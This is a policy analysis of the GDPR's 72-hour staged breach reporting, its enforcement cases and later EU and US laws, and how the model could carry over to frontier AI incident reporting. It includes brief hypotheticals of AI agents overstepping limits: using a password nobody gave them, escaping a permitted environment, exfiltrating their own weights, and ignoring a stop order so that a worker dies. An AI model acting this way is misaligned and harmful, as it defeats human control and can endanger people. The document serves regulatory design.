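# Staged Incident Reporting for Frontier AI Developers on the Model of the GDPR's 72-Hour Rule

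## How the GDPR's 72-hour rule works, and why it is considered for AI

Staged incident reporting lets an organisation meet a legal duty to report an incident before it understands what went wrong. The organisation sends the authority an early, incomplete report, adds to it or corrects it in follow-up reports, and closes the case with a final report. A well-known example is Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data and lets it supply missing information later.

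Staged reporting is considered for AI because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may learn of an incident long before they can explain it. For example, a developer's staff may discover that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, has used a password that nobody gave it. They may need weeks to find out whether the cause was the model's training, a badly worded instruction, a fault in the surrounding software or an outsider who tampered with the agent's inputs, and they may never find out. If the law requires an explanation, the developer will wait until it has one, and the authority will learn of the incident late. A developer that has to report quickly will instead file a report that consists largely of what it does not know, and it will worry about how a regulator or a court will read those admissions.

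### Article 33, paragraph by paragraph

The duty to report falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor, such as a hosting firm, handles the data on the controller's behalf. Reports go to the supervisory authority, the national data protection regulator. These regulators are members of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which explains how it reads the article in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). Most of that text dates from 2017.

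A personal data breach includes more than hacking. The legal definition covers any breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access, whether by accident or by an unlawful act. The EDPB also treats a temporary loss of access as a breach, even if every record comes back intact. For example, if a hospital cannot open its patients' records for a few hours, operations may be cancelled and lives put at risk.

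**Paragraph 1** requires the controller to notify the authority of a breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. The main standard is the absence of undue delay, and 72 hours is the outer limit. A controller that has everything it needs on the first afternoon but files in the 71st hour has a weak claim to have met the main standard, particularly after a grave breach, because gravity counts in judging whether the report was prompt. The words "where feasible" allow a controller to file after 72 hours, but it must then give its reasons for the delay.

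The same paragraph exempts breaches that are "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The standard example is the loss of a strongly encrypted laptop or phone when the controller still holds the key and has another copy of the data. If the controller learns later, even after a year, that someone has stolen the key or that the encryption software has a flaw, it must reassess the risk and may then have to report the breach. A controller that fails to report because it wrongly believes its data was encrypted violates Article 33.

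**Paragraph 2** requires a processor to tell the controller of a breach "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it, in the wording that GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces, but sets no limit in hours. The processor only has to establish that a breach has occurred and report it, because assessing the risk is the controller's job. The EDPB recommends that the processor report promptly and provide details in phases. In principle, the controller counts as aware once the processor has told it. A slow processor can therefore delay the start of the controller's 72 hours, which is why the EDPB wants the contract between them to address early notice. If one incident at a hosting company affects fifty customers, the company has to report to all fifty.

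**Paragraph 3** lists what a report must contain at the least:

- the nature of the breach, with the categories and approximate numbers of people and of data records where possible;
- the name and contact details of the data protection officer or another person who can say more;
- the likely consequences;
- the measures the controller has taken or proposes to take, including any that limit the harm.

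Article 33 does not require a report to explain the cause of the breach, though a controller will often have to mention it when describing the nature of the breach. The numbers do not have to be exact either, and the EDPB tells controllers not to delay a report because they lack precise figures.

Paragraph 4 allows staged reporting. Where the controller cannot provide everything at once, "the information may be provided in phases without undue further delay". The Board's example is a cyberattack that takes an in-depth forensic investigation to understand. It recommends that the controller state in its first report that information is missing and that more will follow, and that the authority agree with it how and when. Paragraph 1 requires reasons only when the notification itself is late, but the Board writes that phased information is permissible provided the controller gives reasons for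 the delay. The safe course is therefore to explain each gap, even in a report that arrives on time.

Paragraph 5 requires the controller to keep its own record of every personal data breach, including those exempt from reporting. Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* reproduces the wording, which requires the record to include the facts of the breach, its effects and the remedial action, and to enable the authority to check compliance with the article. An authority that doubts a decision not to report can therefore ask for the record.

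Under Article 83(4), a controller that fails to notify risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €400 million. The EDPB adds that a failure to report may reveal poor security, which the authority can punish as a separate infringement.

A controller established in the EU with users in several member states reports a breach to one lead authority. But a controller with no establishment in the EU has to notify the authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them.

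### When the clock starts

The deadline in paragraph 1 depends on when the controller becomes "aware" of a breach, but the GDPR does not define "aware". The EDPB considers a controller aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A suspicion is not enough, though a controller can meet this standard well before it can explain the incident.

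A controller that loses a USB stick with unencrypted customer data will often never learn whether anyone read the files, so it cannot establish a breach of confidentiality. But it is certain that the stick is gone, and losing the data is itself a breach, so the controller becomes aware of the breach when it notices the loss. If a stranger writes to report having received another customer's data and encloses proof, the controller becomes aware when it receives the letter. If a controller detects a possible intrusion into its network, it becomes aware only once a check of its systems confirms that someone reached personal data.

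After the first alert, the EDPB allows the controller "a short period of investigation" before it counts as aware of a breach, and the 72-hour clock does not run during this period. The EDPB does not define "short" in hours, but it expects the controller to start as soon as possible and to finish soon after the alert, except in exceptional cases. This first inquiry only has to establish whether a breach has occurred. The controller determines who did it, how, and how far it went in the longer investigation that follows. That investigation also includes the risk assessment, which the controller carries out while the 72 hours are running.

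Such a rule could reward companies for not investigating, since a company that never investigates never becomes certain that a breach has occurred. The Board responds that the GDPR separately requires controllers to have the technical and organisational means to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place, so a company without them is already violating another duty. It adds that if a controller fails to act on an alert in good time and a breach then comes to light, the authority can treat the inaction as a failure to notify. In that sense, awareness depends partly on what a diligent organisation would have known, though the Board does not include "should have known" in its definition.

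### Correcting, withdrawing and bundling

Requiring reports based on little evidence will produce some false alarms. If the later investigation shows that the controller contained the incident and no breach occurred, the controller tells the authority, and the incident is recorded as not being a breach. The EDPB states that a controller faces "no penalty" for such a false alarm. Its example is again a USB stick, which turns up misfiled in the controller's own offices after the report has gone in. This assurance covers only the false alarm itself, not whatever else the report reveals about the controller's security.

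Bundling reduces the number of reports a controller must file about real breaches. Strictly, each breach needs its own report. But if a controller investigating one breach discovers several similar ones, the Board accepts a single report for all of them, provided they concern the same type of data, breached in the same way, over a relatively short time. The causes may differ. The controller may take longer than 72 hours to assemble the bundled report if it gives reasons, although the Board warns that this should not become a habit. Breaches that involve different types of data and happened in different ways still need separate reports.

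### An invented breach, hour by hour

An online optician has 40,000 customers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, one of them forwards a fake email made to look like it came from the shop, which quotes the details of a real order. Somebody has the order data, but the shop does not know whether it leaked from its own systems, the courier or the customer's mailbox. The shop is not yet aware of a breach in the GDPR's sense, but it has been alerted to a possible one and must start investigating.

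By 3 p.m. the engineers have found that someone used an employee's password to log in to the order system on Saturday night, from a country where the shop has no staff. This looks like an intrusion, but they do not know whether it was just the employee logging in on holiday, or whether the person opened any customer data.

At 6 p.m. the employee has confirmed that she was at home all weekend, and the database log shows that the Saturday visitor exported a customer table. The shop is now aware of the breach, so the 72 hours run until Thursday evening. Nobody yet knows how many customers the export covered, whether the file left the network, who the intruder is or how they got the password.

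On Tuesday the shop assesses the risk. The exemption does not apply, because order records contain home addresses and lens prescriptions, which are health data, and a fraudster is evidently already active. The risk is high, so Article 34 also requires the shop to tell the affected people without undue delay. The shop warns all its customers the same day because it does not know which of them are in the file.

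The shop sends its first report to the authority at 4 p.m. on Wednesday, 46 hours after becoming aware of the breach. The report describes an unauthorised export of customer data affecting up to 40,000 people, names a contact, and lists fraud and the exposure of health data as likely consequences. It also states that the shop has locked the account and reset all staff passwords. It does not yet give a cause, but the shop promises more information within two weeks, and the authority agrees to that date.

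Eight days after the first email, a forensic firm has reconstructed the export. It contained data on 6,200 customers, all from one country, including scans of insurance cards that some had attached to their orders and the shop had forgotten it kept. The follow-up report therefore lists far fewer people affected than the first one did, but more sensitive data. How the password was obtained is still unknown.

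In the sixth week the firm finds that the employee had typed her password into a fake login page. The shop reports this to the authority, along with its remedies, a second login step for staff and the deletion of the old scans. The shop does not know who the intruder was and does not expect to find out, and the authority closes the case without an answer. Article 33 does not provide for a final report as such or set a deadline for the last facts, so the shop and the authority have had to decide between themselves how to end the process.

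If the Saturday visitor had turned out to be a contractor with permission, the shop would have asked the authority to record the incident as no breach, without penalty. A dispute could have arisen if the customer's email had sat unread in a support inbox until Friday. The shop could still have filed within 72 hours of confirming the breach, but the authority might have found a failure to notify anyway.

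### Changes under discussion: the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would extend the Article 33 deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to result in a high risk. The package also includes a single reporting point for cybersecurity and data incidents, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). This follows the Commission's principle of "report once, share many" and is meant to reduce overlap between laws. A company may now have to report an incident under the GDPR and also under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and DORA, its counterpart for the financial sector, according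 to a European Parliament summary.

The higher threshold matters more than the extra day. At present, a controller that cannot tell how dangerous a breach is must report it, because it cannot conclude that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, the same uncertainty would weigh against reporting, because the controller could not conclude that a high risk is likely either. Staged reporting is meant for cases with missing facts, and the change would keep some of those cases out of the system. "High risk" is also the level at which the controller must already inform the affected people. The authority would therefore hear of fewer of the borderline cases in which the EDPB says the authority's advice on whether to inform them is most useful.

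None of this is law, and the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold apply until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a new text and it takes effect. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The German news site KIberblick reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the position keeps both the 96 hours and the high-risk threshold, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text as a whole. The governments rejected the single EU entry point and want one in each country, with an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can begin only when Parliament has its own position, which KIberblick, citing netzpolitik.org, expects in February 2027, although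 EU heads of government had asked for agreement by the end of 2026.

### The EDPB's standard form

The Board has drafted a common form for all national authorities, the *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), which it adopted for consultation on 8 June. The consultation closed on 5 August, and the EDPB (2026) had said it would then decide when the authorities should start using the form. The Board does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

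The draft is useful to anyone designing a staged duty because it turns "in phases" into boxes to tick. The controller marks the report as new or as a follow-up, and as complete or incomplete. A follow-up can also withdraw the earlier report, with reasons. Many questions offer two answers for missing knowledge. A controller can answer "to be determined" or "cannot be determined" for when the breach occurred, and "to be determined" or "unknown" for its cause. For both questions, the form offers "to be determined" only in an incomplete report. The optician could have used it on the Wednesday, but to file a complete report later, it would have had to give an answer or admit that it had looked and found none. The draft does not apply this limit consistently, since "to be determined" is also an option for the severity of the impact and is not tied to incomplete reports there.

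The controller must, however, always enter the date and time at which it became aware of the breach, and a further field for the reasons appears if the report is late. The draft reverses this condition, so the field would appear while the 72 hours are still running, but the final version will presumably fix the error. The template also has an optional list of attachments, including the controller's own risk assessment and the forensic report. In *Comments on the EDPB Template [2026] for personal data breach notification*, Peter Craddock objects that requests for internal risk assessments go beyond Article 33 and that an authority might treat a refusal as a lack of cooperation. Marking the list as not mandatory answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because a company with an awkward document will still wonder how the authority will interpret its absence.

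### What might carry over to AI

"AI safety incident" has no single agreed meaning. Broadly, it is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or a developer loses some of the control or security meant to prevent such harm, for instance when an agent breaks out of its permitted environment or a thief copies the model. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm or become an incident but did not. If a second check had stopped the agent with the stolen password from logging in, that would have been a near miss. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use narrower legal terms. Laws usually identify frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models.

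Several features of Article 33 could probably apply to AI with little change. The clock can start when a developer is reasonably certain that an incident happened, even if the cause is unknown. The report can have a short list of required contents, which developers can complete with estimates and open questions. A developer could correct or withdraw a report without being penalized for a false alarm, and could report a series of similar incidents together. Under the GDPR, a processor must notify the controller of a breach. A similar duty could apply where one company trains a model and another runs it, since the company that sees the incident may not be the one that has to report it. The internal record could also include near misses too minor to report individually.

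The trigger for reporting is harder to define for AI. The GDPR defines personal data, and a company can usually confirm from its logs that data was lost or disclosed, as the optician did, before it knows who was responsible or how it happened. With an AI agent, whether there was an incident at all can depend on the cause. An agent that uses a password nobody meant it to have may have overstepped its limits, or it may have followed an instruction that a careless engineer left in its files. Until the developer knows which, it may not know whether it has anything to report.

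## What breach reporting has achieved, and how later laws changed the model

Article 33 has applied since 25 May 2018, so regulators have more than eight years of experience with reports from organisations that did not yet know what had happened. The regulators' figures show that organisations file many reports, but it is much harder to tell from these figures whether early reports reduce harm, or how often a first report is late or misleading. The regulators' decisions against individual companies give better evidence on both questions.

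### How many reports arrive, and what happens to them

The law firm DLA Piper collects breach figures from data protection authorities across Europe every year. The authorities received an average of 443 notifications a day in 2025, 22% more than the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026). That is about 160,000 over the year. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) notes that the daily average had never passed 400 before. A year earlier, it had risen only from 335 to 363, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey January 2025* (2025). TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* lists geopolitical tensions, new technology and new laws as possible explanations for the jump. Nobody has established how much of it came from more breaches and how much from more reporting.

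National figures move in different directions. The *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 6,521 valid notifications to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in 2025, a fall of 16%. The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) counted 39,407, up from 37,839 in 2024, although another AP document puts the 2025 figure at over 44,000. Even on the lower count, the Netherlands accounts for about a quarter of DLA Piper's European total, with some 4% of the EU's population. Dutch organisations are hardly that much worse at protecting data, so the counts must reflect reporting habits at least as much as breaches. The counts also include many reports of the same breach. In one earlier year, 28 breaches at Dutch IT suppliers led to 1,800 reports from the suppliers' customers, according to Security Management's *Veel meer datalekken door cyberaanvallen gemeld*.

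Most of these incidents need little investigation. Half of the Irish notifications were about letters or emails sent to the wrong person, and only 2,428 of the Dutch ones, about 6%, involved cyberattacks. An office that puts the wrong document in an envelope knows the cause as soon as it hears of the mistake, and can usually file a complete report at once. The large totals are therefore weak evidence of how well phased reporting works in the cases that need it.

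The DPC's chapter on breaches gives no figure for late reports. According to one DPC inquiry, the University of Limerick reported twelve breaches between November 2018 and January 2020, three of them after the 72-hour deadline. This is a single organisation that the DPC had chosen to investigate, so its record may not be typical.

The DPC had finished assessing 85% of the 2025 notifications by the end of that year, but it takes formal action far less often. It issued ten final decisions in 2025 on all subjects, and two of them, against the University of Limerick and a Dublin education board, included a finding of late notification. Both concerned breaches that were at least five years old, so two in 6,521 is not a true rate, but it gives an idea of the scale. In August 2026 the DPC issued a decision against Ireland's health service, which had also reported a breach late. The AP writes that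 the volume of reports forces it to prioritise the breaches most dangerous to victims.

### Twitter: when a company ought to have known

The Twitter decision of 9 December 2020 concerned a bug in the company's Android app. If a user with a protected account changed their email address, the account lost its protection, so that posts meant for approved followers became public. Twitter International Company in Dublin was the controller, and its American parent company, Twitter Inc., was the processor. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021) gives this timeline:

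- 26 December 2018: a contractor that assesses bug reports for Twitter receives a report of the fault.
- 29 December: the contractor sends its assessment to Twitter Inc.
- 2 January 2019: Twitter Inc. starts a security review, after a weekend and New Year's Day.
- 3 January: Twitter Inc. concludes that the bug may be a personal data breach.
- 4 January: its staff open an incident ticket but fail to add the data protection officer.
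- 7 January: the Dublin company learns of the breach.
- 8 January: the Dublin company reports it to the DPC.

Twitter argued that it had met the deadline because the controller had known of the breach for only one day. The DPC replied that the controller "ought to have been aware" by 3 January at the latest, which put the deadline at 6 January. It reasoned that if the 72 hours started only when a processor told the controller of a breach, the processor's failure to do so would excuse the controller and undermine the duty to report. The DPC also did not accept the holidays as a reason for the delay between 29 December and 2 January, because Twitter's service and the risk to its users had continued throughout.

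This goes further than the EDPB's guidelines, under which a controller in principle becomes aware when the processor informs it. The DPC added a form of "should have known" standard for cases in which the company's own procedure failed. The reasoning is easier to accept for two companies in one group than for a small firm that depends on a large, unrelated cloud provider.

Twitter used phased reporting in the ordinary way. On 16 January it sent a follow-up report, which put the number of affected users in Europe at 88,726 and explained that its logs did not go back far enough to identify everyone. The DPC examined only when Twitter reported the breach and how well it kept records. It found that the records did not give the reasons for the delay or show how Twitter had assessed the risk, and it needed several rounds of questions to reconstruct the events. The inadequate records violated the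 duty in Article 33(5) to document a breach.

The DPC fined Twitter $500,000, which it converted to €450,000. It had proposed a smaller fine, but other European authorities objected and the EDPB instructed it to raise the amount.

### Booking.com: investigating before reporting

In December 2018 a fraudster phoned hotels in the United Arab Emirates, posed as a Booking.com employee and persuaded staff at forty of them to give up their login details. The logins gave access to the booking data of more than 4,000 people, including the credit card details of more than 250 customers, in 97 cases with the security code. WSGR Data Advisor's *Booking.com Fined EUR 475,000 for Failure to Timely Notify Dutch Supervisory Authority* (2021) describes and quotes from the decision by the Dutch data protection authority (AP).

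One of the hotels wrote to Booking.com on 9 January 2019 about a guest who had received a suspicious request for card details from someone who knew about the reservation. It wrote again on 13 January about a second guest. Booking.com investigated, warned the affected customers on 4 February and reported to the AP on 7 February. According to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*, the AP held that the company had been aware since 13 January and so reported 22 days late.

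The AP gave three grounds for that date. The fraudsters had used exact details of reservations made through Booking.com, the hotel manager suspected a security incident in Booking.com's system, and the subject line of the second email mentioned fraud and leaked guest information. Booking.com had not yet confirmed anything from its own logs. In the optician's case in the previous section, one forwarded email was only an alert, and the shop became aware when it found the export. The Booking.com decision suggests that a second complaint matching the first, from a business partner with a plausible explanation, can be enough to make a company aware. A cautious company would therefore treat the "short period of investigation" as very short.

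Booking.com's internal procedures had also failed. The hotel had not used the portal meant for such warnings, and the employee who opened the email did not immediately forward it to the security team. The AP accepted neither as an excuse. A controller must investigate every possible sign of a breach, however it arrives.

The AP's main criticism was that Booking.com "deliberately chose to first conduct a thorough investigation" when, in the AP's view, it could have filed a provisional notification and supplemented it later. Of the three decisions, this one shows the purpose of phased reporting most clearly, because the AP treated the choice to wait for a full explanation as the violation. The AP set the fine at €475,000 after deducting €50,000 because Booking.com had warned its customers and partners and offered to compensate losses. Park's *Case Study of the GDPR Violation by Booking.com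 B.V* dates the fine to 10 December 2020.

### Meta: a fast report with too little in it

Meta, then called Facebook, reported quickly. Between 14 and 28 September 2018, attackers exploited a combination of features, including a new video uploader, to obtain digital keys to other users' profiles. They used each key to reach more accounts and got into about 29 million, including some 3 million in Europe. Facebook's security staff noticed an unusual rise in video uploads and soon disabled the function. The company's Irish subsidiary notified the DPC on 28 September, the last day of the attack.

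More than six years later, on 12 December 2024, the DPC fined the subsidiary €8 million over the contents of that notification, according to its *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*. Meta had left out information that it "could and should have included" on the nature of the breach, the categories of people and of records affected, and the likely consequences, which are most of the items that Article 33(3) requires. A further €3 million was for failing to keep a record of the facts at the time. The remaining €240 million of the €251 million total concerned the design of the platform, which had allowed the attack. No other European authority objected to the draft decisions.

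Article 33(4) allows a company to leave out of its first report facts it does not have, but not facts it has or could reasonably estimate. To apply this test, the authority needs a record from the day of filing that shows what the company knew. Twitter and Meta both lacked an adequate one. A log of each new fact and the time somebody learned it would expose a company that withheld facts, but it would give just as much protection to an honest company.

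None of the three companies was fined for omitting something it could not yet have known. Twitter and Booking.com reported late, and Meta left out information it could have included. Three cases are a small sample, but they give a developer with an unexplained incident little reason to fear submitting an early report that is open about its gaps. Reporting late is the greater risk. The DPC opened the Twitter inquiry, and the AP the Booking.com one, because the companies' own notifications showed that more than 72 hours had passed.

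### What makes companies report, and how candidly

In its January 2025 survey, DLA Piper suggested that the number of notifications had levelled off because organisations were becoming wary of investigations, fines and compensation claims. The law firm inferred this from the flat numbers, but notifications rose by 22% the following year even though the threat of fines remained. Wariness may still affect individual decisions, but it cannot explain the trend alone.

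The Irish fall of 16% is equally ambiguous. The DPC suggests that organisations may have improved their compliance with the GDPR, or may have decided that more of their breaches fell below the reporting threshold. To find out more, it has started to examine the internal records required by Article 33(5), which should also list unreported breaches. This is the right way to study under-reporting, because notification counts leave those breaches out.

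There are signs of over-reporting too. In 55% of the breaches reported to the DPC in 2025, the DPC found a low risk to people or could identify no risk. Under a separate law for telecom companies, the DPC received 731 notifications that year and found that 151 of them, about a fifth, had not been required. A high-risk threshold, like the one in the Digital Omnibus, would remove most such cases, but it would have the drawback discussed in the previous section.

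Organisations often play down serious breaches. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) analysed how organisations that had reported a cyberattack rated the risk to the people affected. Where the attackers had reached especially sensitive data, such as medical records, 66% of the organisations rated the risk as low and 34% as high. The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, called this a systematic underestimation, according to Computable. Some of the low ratings may be due to how little organisations know in the first days. But uncertainty alone would presumably lead to errors in both directions, and organisations have a reason to prefer a low rating, since they must inform the victims only if the risk is high.

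Close supervision seems to help. After the fine, the AP monitored Booking.com more intensively, and during that period the company reported several cases of fraud on time, according to PrivacyWeb's *Booking.com meldt datalekken op tijd na ingrijpen AP*. This is weak evidence for the effect of fines on other companies, because it covers only one company, which knew the regulator was watching. It does show that a large platform can meet the 72-hour deadline even when attackers usually get in through its partners.

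The effect on harm is the least certain part of the record, because none of these counts links a report to the losses of the people concerned. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare similar breaches reported early and late, and follow the victims. The cases do show how a report can fail to help people even when it puts the regulator in a position to protect them. The City of Dublin Education and Training Board, the education board in the DPC's 2025 decisions, reported malware on a server that held the data of about 13,000 student grant applicants, including health data. The DPC asked the board to warn the applicants. The board declined to do so until 16 December 2020, more than two years after it had become aware of the breach, and for two years the report made no difference to the applicants. In June 2025 the DPC fined the board €125,000, a substantially reduced amount because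 the board had accepted the findings and apologised.

### A warning before the report

Later cybersecurity laws kept the 72-hour report in most cases and added stages around it. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* describes the European ones. NIS2, which member states had to turn into national law by 17 October 2024, applies to operators of critical services such as energy and transport. DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, from routers to software, and its reporting duties began in September 2026. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the requirement is not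 yet in effect.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | First deadline | Next stage | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after awareness | Missing facts without undue further delay | None prescribed |
| NIS2 | Operators of critical services, to the national authority or response team | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the 72-hour report, or after the operator has dealt with a longer incident |
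| DORA | Financial firms, to their supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the latest intermediate report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | Incidents: one month after the 72-hour report. Exploited vulnerabilities: 14 days after a fix is available |
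| CIRCIA (duty not yet in effect) | Critical infrastructure companies, to CISA | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Supplements when substantial new information emerges | No fixed date |

NIS2 has a 24-hour warning because its reports go to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), or to an authority that works with one. Such a team can help the victim and alert others, whereas a data protection authority mainly supervises. Attackers often use the same method against many targets within days, so a warning quickly becomes less useful. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". The preamble to NIS2 similarly describes the stages as a balance between swift reports, which limit the spread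 of an incident and let the victim ask for help, and thorough ones, from which others can learn.

The early warning can therefore be very short. Under NIS2, the operator has to state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. This allows NIS2 to require more in the 72-hour report than the GDPR does. That report must include an initial assessment of severity and impact and, where available, indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the address of an attacker's server, that other companies can search for in their own systems.

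A 24-hour warning adds paperwork during an attack, often for the same few people who are trying to stop it. NIS2's preamble says member states should make sure that reporting does not draw resources away from handling the incident. Whether the warning justifies the extra work depends on what the recipient can do with it in the two days before the fuller report is due. An authority that has no means to help and nobody else to warn might as well wait for that report.

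These laws also settle when a case is over, which the optician and the authority had to decide between themselves. But they treat unknown causes differently. A final report under NIS2 must give the type of threat or the root cause that is "likely to have triggered the incident", so an operator can give its best hypothesis. DORA requires the final report when the root cause analysis is complete and actual figures can replace estimates, whether or not the firm has already put its remedies in place. That suits a bank that can trace a failed payment system to a faulty update. But if nobody ever found the cause of an incident, the case would stay open indefinitely without the one-month limit in DORA's technical standards. The NIS2 wording is the better model for AI incidents.

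NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act widened the reporting triggers in one respect, by including incidents that could cause serious damage even if they have caused none so far. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets manufacturers report near misses voluntarily.

### CIRCIA, a duty still without a rule

CIRCIA shows that defining what must be reported can delay a reporting duty for years. Congress passed the act in 2022 and left CISA to define the details. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final one. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, as Mascellino reports. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

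Companies objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. They feared that its definition of a reportable incident would flood CISA with reports of little importance, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, and that they would have to file the same facts under several laws. CISA held town halls on the proposal in June 2026. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) read them as a sign of how the agency might resolve these issues. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). How far CISA has narrowed the rule is unknown, because the text is not public, as the law firm Wiley notes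 in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

The act's main clock starts when a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. On its face this is a lower standard than the EDPB's "reasonable degree of certainty", so an American company may have to report while a European one could still be investigating. For ransom payments, the clock starts when the company pays, a date that is much harder to dispute than when it formed a belief.

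### Faults of the design and faults of enforcement

A rule that starts the clock at awareness leads to disputes over dates, because an authority has to work out afterwards what particular people knew on a particular day. Twitter and Booking.com both lost cases over such a date. A law can reduce the problem by tying the clock to an observable event where one exists, as CIRCIA does with ransom payments. Most incidents have no such event, and starting the clock at every alert would produce many reports of false alarms.

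Some excess reporting is also unavoidable, because a company that has to file before it is sure will sometimes report an incident that turns out to be harmless. The problem looks larger than it is in the Irish figures, because many of the reports there concern misdirected letters, which have nothing to do with uncertainty. A duty limited to a few dozen frontier developers would not produce anywhere near as many reports unless its trigger were extremely loose.

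The low risk ratings in the Dutch analysis stem partly from the rule's design, which lets the company rate its own incident when it knows least and attaches a further duty to a high rating. Yet an authority could correct for this by checking the ratings of the gravest cases and asking for new ones once the facts are known. The AP could identify the pattern from the notifications it already had.

The long delays occur in enforcement. The DPC took less than two years to reach a decision on Twitter and more than six on Meta. The University of Limerick waited nearly six years for a decision after the last of its reports. If an AI regulator took six years, it would be ruling on models that the developer had long since withdrawn, and on staff who had left. Penalties also vary widely between countries. In 2025 Slovakia imposed 542 GDPR fines, for infringements of all kinds, averaging less than €900,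 while France imposed 84 totalling €486 million, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*.

A more serious weakness is that enforcement has fallen mostly on organisations that did report. All the fines described here followed a notification by the company itself, while a company that stays silent is at risk mainly from a leak, a complaint or an inspection. The DPC is trying to change this by examining internal records, some seven years after the duty began. But if a breach is missing from those records too, an inspector who comes across it still has to find out whether the company concealed it or never noticed it.

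## The reporting duties frontier developers already have

Several laws already require frontier developers to report AI incidents, whether or not anyone's personal data is involved. The EU's AI Act has covered the most capable models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar law in Illinois probably does too. At the US federal level, the White House has demanded immediate disclosure, three agencies have published voluntary practices, and members of Congress have proposed three bills.

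A hypothetical accident makes these rules easier to compare. An AI agent runs a warehouse's loading machinery. On 1 March staff order it to stop, but the machinery keeps moving and a worker dies. The frontier developer that trained the underlying model learns the same day that its model was running the agent. The developer does not know whether the model ignored the order or a fault in the warehouse's software blocked it. On 9 March its engineers recover a log showing that the model received the order and carried on, but they cannot explain why.

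### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a product built on a model, like the warehouse agent. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which quotes the article, they must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

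The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. But it clearly requires that some harm has occurred, so if an agent breaks out of its test environment and causes no harm, the provider has no serious incident to report.

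Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not mention incomplete reports or updates. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that providers can choose to sign. The final text dates from 10 July 2025, and Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) is an unofficial online copy of it. The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on what its model contributed to:

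- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or their removal by the model itself;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

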